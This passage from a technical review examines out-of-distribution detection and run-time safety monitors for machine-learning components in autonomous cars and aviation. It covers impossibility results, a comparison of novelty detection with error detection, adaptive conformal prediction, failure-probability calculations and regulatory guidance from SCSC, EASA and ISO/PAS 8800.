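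Training of that kind helps against the changes it covers, and adding a second, different kind of sensor makes the attack harder. The novelty log may look normal during an attack, so a novelty check is not a reliable security measure, and disagreement between sensors is again the more useful record.

### No detector is good against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues prove that no novelty score can avoid all these failures, even with perfect knowledge of the covered distribution $P$. A novelty score reduces each reading to a single number. For practically any score, there is another distribution $Q$ that produces the same numbers equally often from different readings. The check then flags readings from $Q$ as often as readings from $P$, which is no better than chance.

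A shift can change the data greatly without changing the distribution of scores. For example, if the data are two independent standard normal variables and the score is their density, the score depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Moving every point to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$ without changing that distance leaves the distribution of scores the same. The typicality test also misses this shift because it depends on the same distance.

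Choosing a different score only changes which novel readings the check misses. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which covered readings come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel ones from a normal distribution centred on 2. Scoring readings by the true density of the covered distribution gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating higher readings as more novel gives 92%, but it would give 8% if the novel readings were centred on $-2$ instead. Choosing between the two scores therefore requires some idea of what the novel readings look like.

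Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that if covered and uncovered readings overlap, a detector can't in general learn to do as well as possible, even as the amount of covered training data grows. Suppose a certain kind of grey image makes up 10% of covered readings and 50% of uncovered ones, and the share of uncovered readings in operation is $\pi$. Accepting these images causes errors at a rate of $0.5\pi$, and rejecting them causes errors at a rate of $0.1(1-\pi)$. The check should therefore reject them if $\pi$ is above one sixth and accept them otherwise. But the training data contain only covered readings, so they are the same whatever $\pi$ is, and the detector can't learn from them which choice is right.

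Ruling out overlap isn't enough either, because any finite set of training images leaves room between them for uncovered ones, and nothing in the data shows where those are. Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. For ordinary neural networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image 224 pixels square can take $256^{150{,}528}$ different values, so the result is of no practical help to an engineer with 8,160 images.

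### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors are built to answer the wrong question. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those in training, and an uncertainty score measures whether the model is unsure which label to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues accept that such scores sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks, but argue that some errors are unavoidable because these questions can have different answers.

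They also examine the usual remedies:

- **Training on examples of novelty.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection of most new classes. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, which are precisely the conditions a car has to cope with.
- **Adding a class for "anything else".** A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, recognised bottles and cans as novel. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.
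- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters.** This epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, so in their experiment detection got worse with more data.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still states that OOD detection requires accurate epistemic uncertainty, because novel inputs should fall outside the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully refute this. They trained a linear layer on fixed features, and such a layer has so few parameters that enough data determine them, which removes epistemic uncertainty for all inputs. A more flexible model could remain uncertain about heavy rain however many light-rain images it was trained on, though feature collapse is a good reason to doubt that real networks do.

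Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend another approach, the likelihood ratio. If $q(x)$ is the density of uncovered readings, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{uncovered} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)} .$$

Li and colleagues want this quantity, which for a given $\pi$ depends on $x$ only through the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Nobody knows the real $q$, so engineers use a substitute, such as a model of images in general. A uniform grey image is likely under both models, so its ratio no longer makes it look especially familiar. The method is principled, but how well it works depends on how closely the substitute matches the real $q$.

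Guérin and colleagues object that an engineer needs to detect errors, not novelty. By that standard, Li and colleagues' criticism is less damaging in some cases and more damaging in others. If an unfamiliar van produces the same features as a car at the same distance, the distance estimate is right, and failing to flag the van as unfamiliar does no harm. But if the van produces the features of a car at half the distance, the estimate is wrong, and no score based on those features can reveal the error.

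### Restrictions that make detection possible again

The impossibility proofs allow the unknown to be anything at all. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show what changes when engineers can assume more:

| Assumption | Can a detector learn from covered data alone? |
| --- | --- |
| No overlap between covered and uncovered readings | Not in general |
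| A gap of more than $\tau$ between them | Yes |
| No overlap, and a sufficiently smooth density for either kind | Yes |
| No overlap, and a convex covered region | Not with two or more variables |
| The same, and covered readings have a density | Yes, but nobody can fix the necessary sample size in advance |

Engineers can also state in advance how many samples are enough if the covered region has a known maximum size and there is either a gap or a smooth density.

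The method for the gap accepts a reading if it lies within $\tau$ of a training reading. Any uncovered reading is more than $\tau$ from every training reading, so the check never accepts one. With more training data, it also rejects fewer covered readings. This is a nearest-neighbour check whose threshold comes from an assumption about the world instead of a calibration set.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1. A grid whose cells are small enough for this rule has 225 cells with two variables and about $10^{15}$ with ten, and the guarantee may require a training reading in nearly every cell that matters. A check on a few measured variables, such as rain, light and speed, is therefore much easier to defend than one on raw pixels. A network can reduce an image to a few features, but the gap must then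 exist between the features, and feature collapse can close it.

Under a convex rule, any reading between two covered readings also counts as covered. That is plausible for temperature but not for every variable. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the training data included no distances between 15 and 45 metres, yet a convex rule would have accepted every distance in that range.

Engineers can also restrict the alternatives to a list of conditions they expect, such as fog, glare and a dirty lens. They can then record examples and train a detector for each, but they shouldn't expect these detectors to recognise anything else. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

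A vehicle can judge a context from several readings, whereas Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes it has only one. In their diagonal example, a single point with $x_1 = x_2$ could be mistaken for an ordinary reading if the variables are rounded, but twenty in a row could not. The check would have to keep the values of both variables, because the density alone looks normal however many readings it collects.

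## What a passed or failed check says about safety

Even a perfect novelty check, one that flagged every input from outside the training distribution and nothing else, would make mistakes as a safety check. It would pass familiar inputs that the learned component gets wrong and reject novel inputs that the component handles correctly.

### Errors that a perfect novelty check misses

Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect check, which is possible in a benchmark because the researchers know which images are novel. They used the same mix of unfamiliar classes, altered images and adversarial attacks that Dang and colleagues later used for their threshold tests. Three familiar image collections and two networks for each brought the total to 54 scenarios. In each, they counted how many of the classifier's errors the perfect check would catch.

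A classifier is always wrong about a class it has no label for, so the check never rejected a correct prediction in scenarios with unfamiliar classes. But in most of these scenarios the check missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also got some ordinary test images wrong. The check missed a larger share of errors in scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

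These figures depend heavily on how many novel images the test contains. If a share $u$ of inputs is novel, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and its error rate on familiar inputs is $e$, then a perfect novelty check catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,e}.$$

One of the classifiers had an error rate of about 6% on ordinary images. The check catches 94% of that classifier's errors if half of all inputs are novel, but only 14% if one input in a hundred is novel.

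Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking at detecting novelty differed from their ranking at detecting errors. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. An engineer who picks a monitor by its published novelty results may therefore pick the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors on errors, with novel images included in the test. This takes little extra work, since test images come with correct answers.

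The same reasoning applies to which data the monitor should treat as normal. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting the boxes, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change adds no computation at run time.

A passed check supports only the claim that the error rate measured in testing still applies. If the component causes one failure per 100,000 journeys in a covered context, passing the check does not lower that rate.

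### Novel conditions that do no harm

The opposite inference, from "unseen" to "unsafe", fails in a simple balancing task. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They then changed the gravity, the length of the pole and its mass. A run was safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. With pole angle $\theta$ and cart position $x$, the safety margin is

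$$\rho = \min_{t}\; \min\big(12-|\theta_t|,\; 2.4-|x_t|\big).$$

This "robustness value" is positive if the whole run is safe. Lin and colleagues also estimated how likely each run's trajectory was, given the training trajectories. For many settings, the likelihood fell sharply while the robustness value stayed high. The controller performed well on average with different pole masses, but worse with stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. A novelty check would have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

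The example covers only short runs of a simple machine, and the controller received exact positions and angles instead of camera images. It still shows why Sinha, Sharma and colleagues want roboticists to ask how competent the whole robot remains in unfamiliar conditions, as they put it in their 2022 paper on the system-level view. An error in one component may not matter if the robot can correct it in time. For example, if the braking car overestimates the distance by 2 metres when it is 90 metres away, later images can correct the mistake. The same error in every image over the last 10 metres could cause a collision, because the car aims to stop only 1 to 3 metres short of the obstacle.

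### Predicting violations instead of novelty

Lin and colleagues propose to predict whether the machine is about to break a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Their monitor repeats these steps:

1. A network predicts the next five states of the machine from the last five.
2. The monitor computes the robustness value $\hat\rho_t$ of the predicted states, which here is the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance.
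3. It raises an alarm if $\hat\rho_t$ is smaller than $C_t$, an allowance for prediction errors.
4. Once the true states are known, it compares them with the prediction and updates the allowance.

An ordinary conformal method would set $C_t$ once, from calibration data, and would need those data to be exchangeable with the new readings. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting it. The allowance is the $(1-\delta_t)$ quantile of the errors recorded so far, and after each comparison

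$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. The term $e_t$ is 1 for a miss, when the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, so a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the allowance, and a prediction within the allowance raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005.

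The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\delta_t$ falls below zero, the method makes the allowance infinite, so the next prediction can't miss. It follows that $\delta_t$ never drops below $-\gamma$. Adding up $T$ updates from a starting value of $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;\le\; \delta + \frac{\delta+\gamma}{\gamma T} \;=\; 0.1 + \frac{21}{T}.$$

After 200 steps the miss rate is at most 20.5%, and after 2,100 steps at most 11%.

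This limits the average over time but guarantees little about any particular moment. Suppose a car drives along an unusually easy road and 900 predictions in a row stay within the allowance. By then $\delta_t$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.55, so the allowance covers only the smallest 45% of past errors. The road then becomes difficult and the next 100 predictions all miss, which brings $\delta_t$ back to 0.1. The miss rate over the 1,000 steps is exactly the intended 10%. But at 20 steps a second, the predictions would have been too optimistic for five seconds straight.

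The guarantee about safety itself is also weak. If the monitor never raises an alarm, the probability that the machine satisfies the safety rule is at least 90%, averaged over a long run. That guarantee is too low for a car. Engineers could choose a much smaller $\delta$, but this would increase the allowance and cause more alarms.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the machine's state, the map and the obstacles. In the braking car, the camera network may misjudge the distance to the obstacle. If it overestimates every distance by 20 metres, the predicted distance and the one recorded afterwards will both be wrong by the same amount, so the prediction will look accurate and the allowance won't widen. The method is therefore better suited to a machine with a reliable independent source of position, such as radar or lidar.

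Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated cars. A small race car drove through a hallway 1.5 metres wide, and in one test its lidar lost 5 of its 21 rays. The other car had trained on a track with one other vehicle and then encountered up to five vehicles. The warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, with a maximum of five.

| Test | Method | Violations predicted | Correct alarms | Warning time |
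| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five rays missing | No allowance | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five rays missing | Fixed conformal | 56% | 85% | 3.1 |
| Five rays missing | Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five rays missing | Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Up to five vehicles | No allowance | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Up to five vehicles | Fixed conformal | 90% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Up to five vehicles | Adaptive | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
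| Up to five vehicles | Adaptive, with retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

With the adaptive allowance alone, the monitor predicted 97% of violations on the track, up from 90%, but almost half of its alarms were false. In the hallway, it predicted no more violations than with the fixed allowance. The large improvement there came from training additional predictors on recordings that Lin and colleagues had collected in the new condition and that had high prediction errors.

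The experiments also included robust conformal prediction, which tolerates a shift up to a limit that engineers set beforehand. Even the ordinary test runs exceeded that limit. In the hallway, the robust method's allowance covered the prediction error only 41% of the time, instead of the intended 90%.

### Why novelty is still a reason for caution

Both studies evaluated novelty checks using information that a vehicle doesn't have. Guérin and colleagues knew the correct label of every image, and Lin and colleagues knew how each run ended. In a new kind of weather, a car has no measured error rate for its distance network or for an error detector, because engineers measured both in contexts covered in training.

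Missing evidence about a context matters because a crash is much worse than an unnecessary stop. Suppose it is 10,000 times as bad, and that stopping is safe. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the probability of a crash from driving on exceeds 1 in 10,000. By the formula for failure-free journeys, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is lower takes about 30,000 independent tests without a crash. Engineers may have no tests at all from a context that training didn't cover. Such a context may still be safe enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

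In the balancing-pole example, Lin and colleagues learned which settings were harmless by simulating each one 100 times. Even 100 runs without a failure would only show that a setting's failure rate is probably below about 3%.

This argument is limited by the risk of the fallback itself. If stopping on a particular road causes a crash once in 1,000 stops, stopping is worthwhile only when driving on is more dangerous than that. Engineers may not know either risk for a new context. This uncertainty favours mild responses and gathering evidence on the spot, for instance by comparing the camera network's distances with the radar's. A new context is then a reason to require such evidence before the vehicle continues at full speed.

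### Adding up the failure probability

A safety argument has to combine these risks into one figure. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of journeys that stay in covered context $c$, and $e_c$ the failure rate there. A share $u$ of journeys enters an uncovered context, and the check detects a share $d$ of these in time. The failure rate is $r$ when the fallback takes over and $m$ when the check misses the change. The overall failure probability per journey is

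$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c \pi_c e_c \;+\; u\,d\,r \;+\; u\,(1-d)\,m .$$

With invented numbers, $u = 0.1\%$ and $d = 90\%$:

| Situation | Share of journeys | Failure rate | Failures per million journeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day, dry | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 7.0 |
| Night, dry | 20% | 2 in 100,000 | 4.0 |
| Wet, covered | 9.9% | 5 in 100,000 | 4.95 |
| Uncovered, detected | 0.09% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
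| Uncovered, missed | 0.01% | 1 in 10 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.85 |

Only one journey in 10,000 enters an uncovered context without an alarm, but these journeys cause over a third of the failures. Removing the check would raise the total to about 116 failures per million journeys if 1 in 10 of all uncovered journeys then failed. Increasing $d$ from 90% to 99% would prevent about nine failures per million journeys, slightly more than would be prevented by halving the component's failure rate in every covered context.

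The value of $d$ alone can mislead, because the number of failures also depends on $m$, the failure rate in the journeys that the check misses. Without the check, the 1,000 uncovered journeys per million cause 100 failures. Suppose all 100 happen in contexts that the check can't detect, and the 900 journeys it detects would have been harmless. The check still detects 90% of uncovered journeys, but total failures are about 117 per million journeys, slightly more than with no check. This example restates Guérin and colleagues' objection in terms of failures.

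The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 1% of covered journeys trigger one, and the fallback is as risky on those journeys as in uncovered contexts, false alarms add about ten failures per million, as many as the missed journeys cause.

### Can anyone justify the detection rate?

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, do a similar calculation for a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Their target is for it to miss a stop sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. They assume that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended scope, for example because the car has crossed into France or the sign design has changed. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so they assume the component always fails there. That leaves 0.15% for failures within the scope.

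They then give credit for two run-time checks:

- An error detector works on images from within the scope. In their example it catches 85 of about 200 missed signs in a labelled test. At their confidence level of 99.99%, this supports a detection rate of at least 30%, and the permitted failure rate in testing rises from 0.15% to 0.21%.
- A satellite positioning check recognises when the car has left Germany. They assume that driving abroad makes up half of all out-of-scope use and that the check detects it 99% of the time. It therefore detects $0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$ of out-of-scope use, and the permitted rate rises to 0.25%.

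Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for a learned novelty check, because engineers have no representative sample of everything outside the system's scope. Engineers can still measure the check's false-alarm rate and compare the check with others on chosen datasets. Kläs and colleagues nevertheless recommend using these checks as a "last line of defense" that will catch some of what the engineers overlooked.

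The objection is sound for the overall detection rate $d$. Cai and Koutsoukos's 92 detected storms support a detection rate for simulated rain, but they don't show how often the car will meet something other than rain, so no test could have produced the 90% in the table above.

But the location check also depends on a judgement. Engineers can test the 99% by driving across the border, but they can't set the 50% without estimating how often cars leave their scope in other ways. If driving abroad were only a fifth of out-of-scope use, the credit would fall from 0.495 to 0.198.

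Engineers can give a learned check partial credit in the same way. Suppose fog accounts for 30% of uncovered journeys, and tests on a representative sample of foggy journeys show that the check detects at least 90% of them. Engineers could then assume that the check detects nothing else and claim $d = 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Using this value instead of 0.9 raises the total in the table from 27 to 89 failures per million. If that is too many, the dependable remedy is to reduce $u$, by collecting data on more contexts or by using location and weather information to keep the car out of uncovered ones.

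Wrong labels in the test data can cancel the benefit of run-time checks. Kläs and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and every wrong label may hide a failure, the permitted failure rate drops from 0.25% back to 0.15%, the rate permitted without either run-time check.

### What current guidance requires

Bloomfield and colleagues advise keeping machine learning out of the guards in their safety-argument template, because a guard needs to be more trustworthy than the sensor it protects and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. Their advice would allow a light sensor that keeps a drone from flying in the dark, but not an autoencoder. Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss learned confidence measures for subtle changes in the environment, but warn that testing them will probably take more diverse data, and possibly more of it, than validating the component itself.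 They add that such a safety argument can be doubted if its guards are so sensitive that they make the wider system unsafe.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), published by the UK-based Safety Critical Systems Club in 2022, sets separate objectives for novel inputs and wrong outputs. Under objective ARC1-2, the system must tolerate inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs, by detecting them and responding suitably. Under ARC1-5, it must tolerate wrong outputs, whatever their cause. The document describes detection methods ranging from checking minimum and maximum values to using groups of networks whose disagreement signals uncertainty.

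*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety Critical Systems Club, suggests replacing a novel input with the closest familiar one as one possible response. That may work for a slightly high temperature reading, but it would be dangerous for a camera image, because the closest familiar image might not contain the obstacle. The Club notes that its objectives rest more on theory than on practical experience. A newer edition, V4, was published in 2024.

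ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers the risk that a vehicle will behave unsafely because of inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in its AI elements. This fits the system-level view, since it starts from how the vehicle behaves rather than whether an input is novel.

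The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, wants both kinds of monitoring. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation to later guidance. Its objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 say that the developer should design the system to

- indicate how much confidence its output deserves,
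- monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution,
- monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits,
- monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level, and
- record the results of this monitoring.

The mention of distribution matters because a range check on each variable would pass the wet motorway at night from the invented context table. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that the framework gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about operation into requirements for the learned component and its data.

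In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation period was three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

Neither the Club's objectives nor EASA's monitoring objectives specify a detection rate. A developer who wants credit for a novelty check therefore has to propose a rate and convince the regulator that the evidence supports it.
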